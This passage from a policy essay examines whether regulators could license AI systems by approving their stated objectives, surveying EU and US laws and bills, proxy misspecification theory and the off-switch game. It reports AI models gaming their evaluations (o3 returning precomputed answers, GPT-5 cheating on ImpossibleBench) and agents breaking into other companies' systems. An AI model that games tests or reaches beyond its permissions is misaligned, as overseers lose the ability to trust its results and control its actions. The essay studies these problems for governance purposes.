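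That is one researcher's interpretation, and the AI Office need not adopt it. If it did, officials could check whether a specification leaves such a conflict open, and one that does would fail.

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, shows how much prose can add to a formula. It ranks OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from the business building on the model, then instructions from the user. It also includes examples. In the first version, the model should refuse a user who wants tips for getting away with shoplifting, but help a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to watch for.

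A reward function could score the second answer higher than the first, but the score would not show why. The reason, given in the prose, is that the shopkeeper wants to prevent theft. An official who knows this can guess how the model should treat a case nobody wrote down, such as a car park owner asking how thieves open cars.

In the same example, a thief can pretend to own a shop. OpenAI's comment on the case treats such a lie as misuse by the user, not a fault in the model. The example also does not settle how much detail a real shopkeeper should get before the answer becomes more useful to thieves. A formula would need a number for that, and whoever chose it would have to decide how much detail is too much. The Model Spec leaves that decision to the model's judgement, which comes from training.

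The chatbot company could write, perhaps sincerely, a specification in which the model respects people's time and encourages them to see their friends. An official who also had the documentation form could see that the company had rewarded the model for something else, without having to understand the model's parameters. This is perhaps the best argument for requiring both documents. But the specification in a Model Report is meant to address systemic risks, so a company might leave out its principles on long conversations unless it thought such conversations could lead to large-scale manipulation.

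### Recommender systems and Reward Reports

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring an objective that people can read. Online platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, which criteria matter most, and why. The video platform with the three-part score would have to tell its users that it considered clicks, next-day satisfaction and reports, but it would not have to publish the weights.

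Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also explain the design and logic of their recommender systems to regulators on request, and offer users at least one feed that does not depend on profiling. A regulator could therefore ask about the weights, but the platform can change them without prior approval. Platforms adjust their recommenders all the time, so requiring approval for every change would be a large burden, while a yearly description would miss most changes.

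In 2022, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Nathan Lambert and colleagues proposed that developers keep "Reward Reports", documents that record what a system is optimising for, the assumptions behind that choice, and each later change. They argued that existing documentation described a model or a dataset at one moment, while a system that learns from its users keeps changing after release. They wrote a sample report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta.

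The proposal's running record remains useful if earlier training objectives still influence a system, as in Brown and Young's mazes, because a document that recorded only the latest objective would omit them. The AI Act partly meets this need by requiring developers to keep their documentation up to date, but no law examined here requires a full history of a system's rewards.

### A US bill that requires tests without a pass mark

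Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the US Senate in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies such a system would have to take part, from the time the developer takes steps to start training.

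The department could ask for the code, the training data, the weights and "detailed information regarding the training", which is far more than 400 words. For the chatbot, the material would presumably include the program that calculated the reward for long conversations. Officials would have skilled testers attack the systems, arrange blind evaluations where feasible, and report the risks to the developer.

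The US Senate bill would also ban developers from deploying a system unless they had taken part in the programme and handed over what the department requested. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. A developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that did badly in the tests, though it would receive a formal report of the risks. The ban covers only systems that leave the developer's custody, so a company that refused to cooperate could keep using its model internally, but it would still owe the daily fine for not taking part.

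Licensing appears in the bill only as a possible next step. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. The programme would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation, and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Gathering evidence first is reasonable for someone who doubts, as Russell did in 2023, that anyone yet knows what to put in a safety licence, but it would not help if a dangerous model arrived during the first few years.

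### The FRONTIER Act's emergency brake

In July 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a more detailed bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). It covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It sorts their developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months.

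| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire a yearly auditor |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

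A developer must exceed both figures to enter a higher tier. A company that spent $20 billion building a superhuman model and sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier. It would not have to register or hire an auditor, and if it never released the model, it would not have to publish a report on it. The official in charge could raise the financial thresholds but not lower them. These rules look like a mistake in a bill about catastrophic risk, because an authority would most want to know about secret projects.

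The public report on each model must cover its languages, kinds of output, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, but it need not mention an objective. The chatbot company could list conversation and general assistance as the intended use. The bill forbids developers from knowingly giving a false impression about anything the report must cover, but that does not include the reward.

Under the bill's registration rule, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The fine for operating without one is $10,000 a day. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Registration differs from a licence because officials cannot reject the statement over objections to the model.

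The verifiers resemble the licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed, but very large developers would have to hire a verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, so it could read the chatbot's reward function. It would report at least every six months on whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it.

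This standard would probably allow the reward for long conversations. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. A chatbot that kept ten million people up late would harm them in ten million separate incidents, each too small to meet this definition. The verifier would have more reason to examine a training reward for breaking into computers.

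If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, after which the Secretary would need new findings to renew it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and deliberate violations would be crimes.

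A licence requires the developer to convince the authority that its model is safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to justify an order at a hearing if the developer demanded one, and the developer could then go to court. This protects companies from arbitrary officials, but it also keeps a model in use when neither side understands it well enough to say whether it is dangerous, which a licence would not allow. The bill lets an order specify corrective action, which in an extreme case might include retraining the model with a different reward. An official could therefore demand a change of objective without having approved the original one.

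### State transparency laws

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, groups them as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Developers must publish plans for managing severe risks and report serious failures, but they do not need a state's permission to release a model.

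California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish much the same basic facts as the FRONTIER Act would require, including the model's intended uses but not its objective. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing their own duties of this kind, and the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists three state laws, including these two, as targets.

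AEI considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The speed of change is a fair objection to an official list of approved objectives, which might be out of date within months, but a weaker objection to making developers publish the objectives they chose themselves. A state could add one line to the list of facts that developers already publish, and the chatbot company would then have to disclose its reward to the public.

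### Blocking a release

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a third federal proposal, a bill covering the most capable models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on accounts from aides and other people close to the talks. The bill would legally require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

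A duty to design for a goal applies to the company's aims rather than the model's objective, so the company could meet it by putting good safeguards around a model trained on any reward. The senators had not published a text, and they still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. It is therefore unclear what would trigger that power, what reviewers could see, or what the penalties would be.

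The federal government has already blocked AI models without a licensing law. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The Department of Commerce dropped the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology firm sued.

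The administration had signed an executive order the same month that invited developers to submit models for voluntary review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Together, the two measures gave companies less certainty than a licence would, because developers could not know in advance what would satisfy the government. Opponents of licensing have to compare it with this sort of improvised control as well as with a free market.

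### Permission to train

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only one of these bills that would require permission before development. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Casar's complaint that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

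According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and a new Secretary would adjust its minimum every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already on the market, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place.

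After the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute covered models and approval to deploy them. These requirements amount to a two-stage licence, like the one for nuclear reactors. The department could inspect models before release. Tom's Guide adds that it could order the owner of a dangerous system to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or disable it.

Under the bill, people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Companies could lose their authorisation, have assets confiscated, and face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, this would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

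Superintelligence would be illegal, so no company could get a licence for it. In the summary by Sanders and Casar, the definition covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The Standard describes the bill's test as surpassing human abilities across most fields. Under the summary's broader wording, officials might conclude that some existing models were already illegal. Licensing would apply only to models above the compute threshold but below the level of superintelligence, which might be a narrow range.

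The sponsors focus on dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, rather than on a written objective, and the new agency would supervise the removal of those capabilities. They were reacting to incidents, cited by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders as reasons for the bill, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped their restrictions and broken into other companies' systems. A department that tested only for such conduct would probably approve the chatbot, including its reward.

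Other members of Congress have proposed narrower bills. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers of advanced systems keep a way to shut them down. It also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal standards agency would develop ways to find and control AI agents. Neither bill would require a licence or a stated objective.

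### After the midterm elections

None of these federal bills had become law by the start of December 2026. They will all lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) listed S. 2938 as still in committee in April 2026. The House and Senate versions of the Sanders and Casar bill also went to committee.

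Before the elections, the FRONTIER Act seemed to have the best chance of passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte told a conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Then the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only weaker state laws, and would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

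The elections improved the prospects of the Sanders and Casar bill, which the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) had described as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of its original supporters, wants the new majority to take up a pause and a ban from its first day. But President Trump remains in office, and The Standard notes that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released. If he vetoed the bill, an override would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member voted. Even a united Democratic party would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

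### Permission and objectives compared

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What triggers it | Can officials refuse or stop a model? | Must the developer state the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | 10^23 operations as a guide; more duties above 10^25 | No approval before release; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model later | Yes, to the authorities on request |
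| EU Code of Practice, Model Reports | In use; voluntary | Signing the Code and having a model with systemic risk | No power of its own | Intended behaviour, but not the reward |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Running an online platform with a recommender system | No approval of the recommender | Main parameters, to the public |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted; New York's starts in January 2027 | Developing frontier models | No licence | No |
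| S. 2938 | Not passed | More than 10^26 operations | Only if the developer does not cooperate | Only if the department asks about training |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it | More than 10^26 operations, then company size | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | No, though a verifier could find it |
| Senate draft | No published text | The most advanced capabilities | Yes, before release | Not among the reported terms |
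| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not passed | At least 10^25 operations | Yes, before development and again before deployment | Not among the published terms |

None of these rules makes permission depend on approval of the system's objective. China requires public chatbots to pass tests before launch, but the tests cover their answers, not their objectives. The AI Act's separate rules on high-risk systems, which will start to apply in December 2027, come closest. Makers of some facial recognition systems will need a certificate from an independent body before selling them. That body will examine technical documentation, which under Annex IV must describe what the system "is designed to optimise for".

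The objective will therefore be in the file when someone decides whether to allow the product. But the examiner will judge the system on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight, and the Act sets no standard for a good or bad objective. A maker could fail for leaving the description out, but should pass if it accurately describes an unattractive objective and meets the other requirements.

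Legislators could combine the two approaches with few new provisions. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would let its new department write the safety rules, and the department could require every application to include the field from the European form and the weight on each reward. The department would then have a statement of the chatbot's objective and the power to refuse the application. It would still need a standard for deciding that rewarding long conversations was unacceptable, and a way to tell whether removing the reward had changed what the model pursued.

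## Writing an objective fit for approval

Even if developers could build systems that pursue exactly the objective in the licence application, and an authority had the power to refuse a licence, somebody would still have to write an objective worth approving. Hibbard's second premise is that people can do this. He proposed human happiness as the objective, defended it for about a decade, and then withdrew it.

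### The happiness classifier

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column in a computer graphics journal, Hibbard (2001) began by rejecting rules of conduct such as Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. He wrote that laws are always ambiguous, and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted instead to give machines an emotion, unconditional love for all humans. The happiness classifier he later wrote into his draft regulation would supply this emotion.

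In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky attacked the classifier with a story that he said might not be true. In the story, researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photos of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then sorted another 100 photos without a mistake, but it did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photos. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

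A happiness classifier could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its trainers label some smiles as positive examples, and some frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative ones. The rules "a smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit every label. They give different answers only when the machine comes across something new, such as a microscopic model of a smiling face. If the machine has learned the second rule and can build things out of molecules, it gets the most reward by filling the galaxy with tiny smiley-faces.

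More examples help less than one might expect. A black-and-white image 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible rules for sorting them into smiles and everything else. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining rules, so a million labelled images would still leave 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000). Learning works only because a learner favours some rules over others, and the rules it favours may not be the ones its trainers intended.

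Two years before, in *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) had called an earlier version of this argument contradictory, because it requires a machine to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley-face from a human face. In an email the same month, he added that he had improved the design in 2004. In the improved design, the machine would keep learning what people and their happiness look like, and the people it already recognised would correct it by agreeing or disagreeing.

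Hibbard has turned out largely right about recognition. Current AI models can easily tell a drawing of a smile from a smiling person and explain the difference. But a machine can know the difference without its reward depending on it. Yudkowsky also repeated his 2003 warning that the reward would seem to work only until the machine grew powerful, and he applied it even to a perfect classifier of human smiles. He expected a machine built to the 2004 design to mass-produce things that counted as people saying yes.

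In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a similar fault, that his machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, but called it moot. The fault he admitted damages the proposal more than the smiley-faces did, because it would arise even if the classifier made no mistakes.

The tank story is encouraging for a licensing authority, because the Pentagon caught the error by testing the classifier on its own photos. Inspectors could do the same with faces the developer had never seen, but they couldn't test a classifier on things nobody has made yet. A classifier with the fault Hibbard admitted could also pass every accuracy test, because the fault is in what a powerful machine would do to get a high score.

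### What a missing term costs

Happiness might just be a bad choice of objective. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) examine what happens in general when an objective leaves out something that people value. They call such an objective a proxy.

Suppose the delivery firm has 100 hours of staff time a week to divide between deliveries (*a* hours) and van maintenance (*b* hours). Its owner values the result at ln *a* + ln *b*. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so the first hour of maintenance is worth much more than the fiftieth. The firm starts with 20 hours of deliveries and tells a program to maximise *a*.

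| Deliveries (a) | Maintenance (b) | True value, ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 |

The program's score rises with each row. The true value rises until the split is even, then collapses. In the last row, the vans get 36 seconds of maintenance a week. An authority that tried the program for a month and stopped at 50 hours would have seen only improvement.

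The collapse depends on three conditions. First, resources must be limited, so that more of one thing eventually means less of another. Second, any change to the world, taken far enough, must become impossible or lead to a bad outcome, often because of diminishing returns. If the owner valued the result at a + b, every row would be worth 100 and the missing term would make no difference. Third, the neglected item must be able to fall far enough. If the law required 20 hours of maintenance, the program would stop at the third row. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy by any method eventually makes people worse off, with no limit on how much, but they do not show how soon this happens.

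They also prove that two remedies work in their model. One is to make the system leave alone everything its objective does not mention, which is hard when nobody has a complete list. The other is to keep changing the objective. At the firm's starting point, an extra hour of deliveries is worth about 1/20 and an extra hour of maintenance about 1/80, so the owner should reward deliveries. Once each gets 50 hours, an extra hour of either is worth the same, and she should stop the program or change its instructions. Changing the objective works only if the system does not waste resources and does not change the world faster than people can react.

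That last condition is awkward for licensing. If an authority takes ten months to approve a new objective, as the FDA does for a typical medicine, the program could go from the first row to the last while the owner waits for permission to correct it. An authority that approves objectives would therefore need to let developers stop a system immediately, and probably also let them correct it within limits agreed in advance.

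### When a proxy is safe to optimise

An authority might hope for a test that separates safe proxies from dangerous ones. Skalse, Howe and colleagues looked for one in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy unhackable if no change that raises the proxy score can lower the true score.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If she rewards it only for the attic, this proxy reward is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). If she rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while having a lower true value.

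That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose it can either clean only the attic, or always clean the kitchen and clean the attic nine times out of ten. The proxy gives the first plan 1 point and the second 0.9. The owner gets 1 point from the first plan and 1.9 from the second, so the proxy favours the worse plan. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or is indifferent between all of them. With a finite list of permitted policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

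Approving a simplified objective therefore cannot guarantee safety unless something also restricts what the system may do or how hard it optimises. But Skalse and colleagues admit that their standard for an unhackable proxy is very strict. Any disagreement with the true objective makes a proxy hackable, even a disagreement over conduct the system would never discover. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because the robot could neglect the dishes and solve climate change instead. They also stress that a system with a hackable proxy will not necessarily hack it.

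*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition of hackability, from earlier work by Laidlaw and colleagues, that would suit an authority better. It starts with a reference policy, such as what the firm does now, and a proxy that tracks the true reward reasonably well under that policy. The proxy is hackable if fully optimising it gives a worse true result than the reference policy. Maximising deliveries fails this test when compared with the firm's starting value of 7.38. It passes if the law requires at least 25 hours of maintenance, because the program then stops at 75 hours of deliveries and a value of 7.54. But the authority can use this test only if it can measure true value at least roughly.

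A small error in the objective can have a large effect. Marklund and colleagues analyse an agent that is rewarded mostly for reaching an end, but also slightly for a means to it. Suppose the reward is 20 for the end and 1 for the means. The agent can collect the smaller reward at every step, but each time it reaches the end, it must wait a hundred steps before it can try again. It then gets about five times as much reward on average by staying at the means forever. An inspector who compared the two rewards might well think the priorities were right.

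### Reward hacking in current models

The theory shows that hacking is possible, but how often it happens has to be measured by experiment. Skalse and colleagues cited a 2022 study that tested flawed rewards written for nine settings and found hacking in five. They added that developers had usually been able to avoid it in practice.

Developers have since found this harder to avoid. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30 per cent) at one set of research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts (less than 1 per cent) at a broader set of software tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to speed up a program but instead found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated.

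METR suggested that the gap may have arisen because the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. This is a problem for a scheme that requires objectives to be written down and open to view. An authority could show the details to inspectors and keep them from the model, but a published objective may end up in the next model's training data.

METR also asked o3 ten times whether this kind of conduct matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. Hibbard expected an intelligent machine to distinguish real success from an imitation. The model did so, at least when asked, but it still cheated.

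Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating more directly in *ImpossibleBench*. They gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. In one version, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks this way. This figure does not estimate how often GPT-5 cheats in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

Experiments by the UK AI Security Institute with programming tricks showed that the problem has continued in 2026. In August, METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, seemed to have been trying mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

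An inspector could have read and approved the objective in most of these cases. "Pass the tests" is explicit and short, and it sounds harmless.

### Whose objective, and who may change it

Hibbard expected the public to accept a rule that machines must love all humans, just as it accepts safety rules for cars and household chemicals. But those safety rules have wide support because almost everyone wants to avoid being injured or poisoned. People disagree much more about what makes a good life and whose interests should give way when they conflict.

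Agreement on a moral theory would not be enough either. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine a "Golem Genie" that will permanently enforce any consistent set of moral principles throughout the universe. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one blissful moment. If told to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If told to satisfy human desires, it rewires people to want only to lie on the ground.

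The genie in the thought experiment has unlimited power and takes every instruction literally. Current AI models have far less power and usually interpret instructions sensibly, so the thought experiment has little relevance to chatbots. It is more relevant to the machines Hibbard wanted to license, and to the idea of approving a single formula for them to maximise.

A board or legislature would have to agree on the formula, and even reasonable members may have no consistent ranking to write down. Suppose three members of a licensing board decide what a home-care robot should put first.

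| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Safety | Privacy | Independence |
| Baker | Privacy | Independence | Safety |
| Chen | Independence | Safety | Privacy |

The board prefers safety to privacy, privacy to independence, and independence to safety, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. No utility function can express this cycle, so the robot's objective would depend on the order in which the chair held the votes. The board could avoid the cycle by having members score each aim and adding up the scores, but then it would have to decide whether one member's 9 means the same as another's.

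Different bodies suit different parts of the job. Engineers can judge whether a formula has an obvious loophole, but they have no special right to decide how much privacy an old man should give up to be safe from falls. A legislature has that right but cannot debate every weight, so it could set the order of priorities and leave the weights to an agency, which would publish them with reasons. Hadfield and Clark's jury-like panels might help with cases the order of priorities doesn't cover. The robot's users should also have some choice, since the old man may care more about privacy than the average voter.

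The power to amend an approved objective may matter more than the first approval. A government that controlled the text could change the conduct of every licensed system at once, perhaps to favour itself before an election. That is a reason to make amendments slow, public and subject to more than a bare majority. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that a fixed proxy eventually goes wrong favours fast amendments. One compromise would let officials add a temporary restriction within a day, but require a long public procedure to change the order of priorities or remove a safeguard.

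An amendment changes the text at once, but not the models that developers have already trained. The authority would have to decide whether developers must retrain or withdraw them. Brown and Young's mazes suggest that traces of the old objective may survive retraining.

### What contracts and laws leave out

Economists and lawyers have long known that a written agreement cannot cover everything. They call a contract that leaves some situations open "incomplete". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list the usual reasons for these gaps, including mistakes, terms that no court could enforce, and the cost of thinking through every contingency and drafting a clause for it.

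Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a robot's reward function to an incomplete contract. They argue that misspecified rewards are a fundamental problem, not merely the result of poor engineering. If they are right, a licensing authority can't solve the problem just by hiring better drafters.

Yet incomplete contracts mostly work. A delivery driver's contract may pay her by the parcel and never mention children crossing the road, but she still slows down for them. The law forbids dangerous driving, her neighbours would think badly of her, and she probably doesn't want to hurt anyone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to include such outside judgements in their decisions by assigning a penalty to actions that the community regards as wrong.

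An approved objective could be short if the system also understood and respected ordinary norms. But an inspector who approved "maximise parcels delivered" would then be relying on norms that the objective doesn't state. An employer can rely on a human driver's upbringing and her fear of prison. A machine has no such fear, and its knowledge of norms comes from training, so the authority would have to examine that training as carefully as the objective.

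The licensing law itself can fail in a similar way. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the research institute LawAI, describes rules that stop serving their purpose because they rely on a badly chosen stand-in for it. In an example from the philosopher H.L.A. Hart, a sign bans vehicles from a park. The ban is too broad if its purpose is to keep out diesel fumes, because it excludes electric cars, and too narrow if its purpose is to prevent loud music, because people can carry in a speaker.

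Some loopholes in real rules have had serious consequences. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circle, so they were never "in orbit". In 1992 the US Congress wrote detailed rules for digital recorders, expecting digital tape to become popular. The rules excluded recordings stored on computer drives, so a court found that they did not apply to an early MP3 player that copied its music from a computer.

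A law on approved objectives would use several such stand-ins: computing power for danger, "objective" for whatever determines conduct, and the approved text for what people value. Hibbard's figure of 10^15 operations a second has already failed in the way the rules for tape recorders did, because the technology took a different course. LawAI recommends using fewer stand-ins, reviewing rules often and stating their purpose in the text. A stated purpose would help a court deal with a company that attaches a planning program to its language model so that it can claim a readable objective.

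A rule can be worth having even if it fits its purpose imperfectly. As LawAI notes, a speed limit of 55 is easier to enforce than an order to drive safely, though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. An approved objective could likewise be useful if the authority treated it as one safeguard among several.

### Approving prohibitions

If nobody can write a complete objective, an authority could approve something narrower, most simply a list of things the system must not do. Russell told the senators that systems that explain how to make biological weapons or defame real people should not be allowed to stay on the market. People with very different ideas of a good life can agree on rules like these, so a list of prohibitions avoids most disputes over values.

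In the delivery example, the legal minimum of 20 hours of maintenance is a prohibition. It raises the program's final result from about 0 to 7.38, even though the objective is still wrong. But the authority can protect maintenance only if it knows that maintenance matters. If drivers' sleep also matters and nobody has set a minimum for it, the program will take the hours from sleep.

Prohibitions can also conflict. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that even a single rule, such as never harming a human, does not determine what to do when every available action, including doing nothing, harms someone. Rules also encourage the search for loopholes that Hibbard feared, and the Soviet missiles are a good example.

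An inspector could check some prohibitions by reading ordinary code. If a separate program blocks every payment above £500, she can read that program and try to bypass it. "Do not defame anyone" is harder to check because only a trained model can apply it, so she would have to rely on tests.

### Leaving the system uncertain

Russell's own answer is to build machines that aim to satisfy human preferences rather than pursue fixed objectives. The machine would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, shows why such a machine might let people switch it off.

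Suppose a household robot could book a holiday for its owner. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that she would like the holiday, which would be worth 10 points to her, and a 30 per cent chance that she would hate it, which would be worth −20. Booking without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average. If the robot asks first and she refuses whenever she would hate the holiday, the average is 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. The robot therefore does better by asking and letting her refuse.

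The advantage depends on how unsure the robot is that she would like the holiday and how far it trusts her answer. If it were certain she would like the holiday, asking would gain nothing. If it thought her answers were no better than a coin toss, asking would be worth only half a point, and it would book the holiday without asking. The design also does not by itself remove the fault Hibbard admitted in 2012, because it might be easier for a machine that serves people's preferences to change them than to satisfy them. The designers would have to specify that it serve either the preferences people have now or those they would form without its interference, and philosophers disagree about which.

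If a developer built a system explicitly in this way, an inspector could read its starting assumptions, how it updates them, and how far it trusts its users, and could check that it never becomes completely certain. Today's large language models contain no such written calculation, so an inspector could test whether they ask before taking a risky step, but could not confirm that they ask because they are uncertain.

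### Bounding the task

An authority could also license a narrow task with limits on time, money and tools. The delivery program, for example, only prints a route, so a flaw in its objective can do little harm. This option is the easiest to inspect, because access rights and spending limits are ordinary computer settings. An inspector could check which systems an AI agent can reach, when it must stop, and whether its logs show that it stayed within its permissions.

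A narrow objective does not by itself limit what the system does. Skalse and colleagues argue that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable when considered as a proxy for everything else people value. An agent told only to pass a test might break into another company's computers to do so. The limits have to come from the system's permissions, which must hold against an agent that is good at getting round them.

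Another approach is to limit how hard the system optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals of this kind, including one from the researcher Jessica Taylor. Her "quantilizer" takes the plans that a trusted source, such as a human dispatcher, would plausibly make and picks at random from the best tenth, rather than choosing the best plan it can find. If one in 10,000 of the dispatcher's plans would be disastrous, the chance of the quantilizer picking one is at most ten times as high, or one in 1,000.

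An inspector could read the fraction, a tenth, and examine the source of plans. The bound holds even if the objective is badly wrong, so it would appeal to an authority that does not trust its own drafting. It also limits how much better the system can be than the dispatcher. Developers would resist that, since they build advanced systems largely to outperform people. The bound also covers only a single choice, so a system that made a thousand such choices a day would need a much safer source of plans.

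### Principles that a model interprets

The last substitute is a text in ordinary language, such as the behaviour specifications developers already write, interpreted by a trained model. This comes closest to what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people consider wrong. Such a model could apply "deliver the parcels, but take care near children" without a formula for care. This approach also avoids much of the genie's overly literal reading of instructions.

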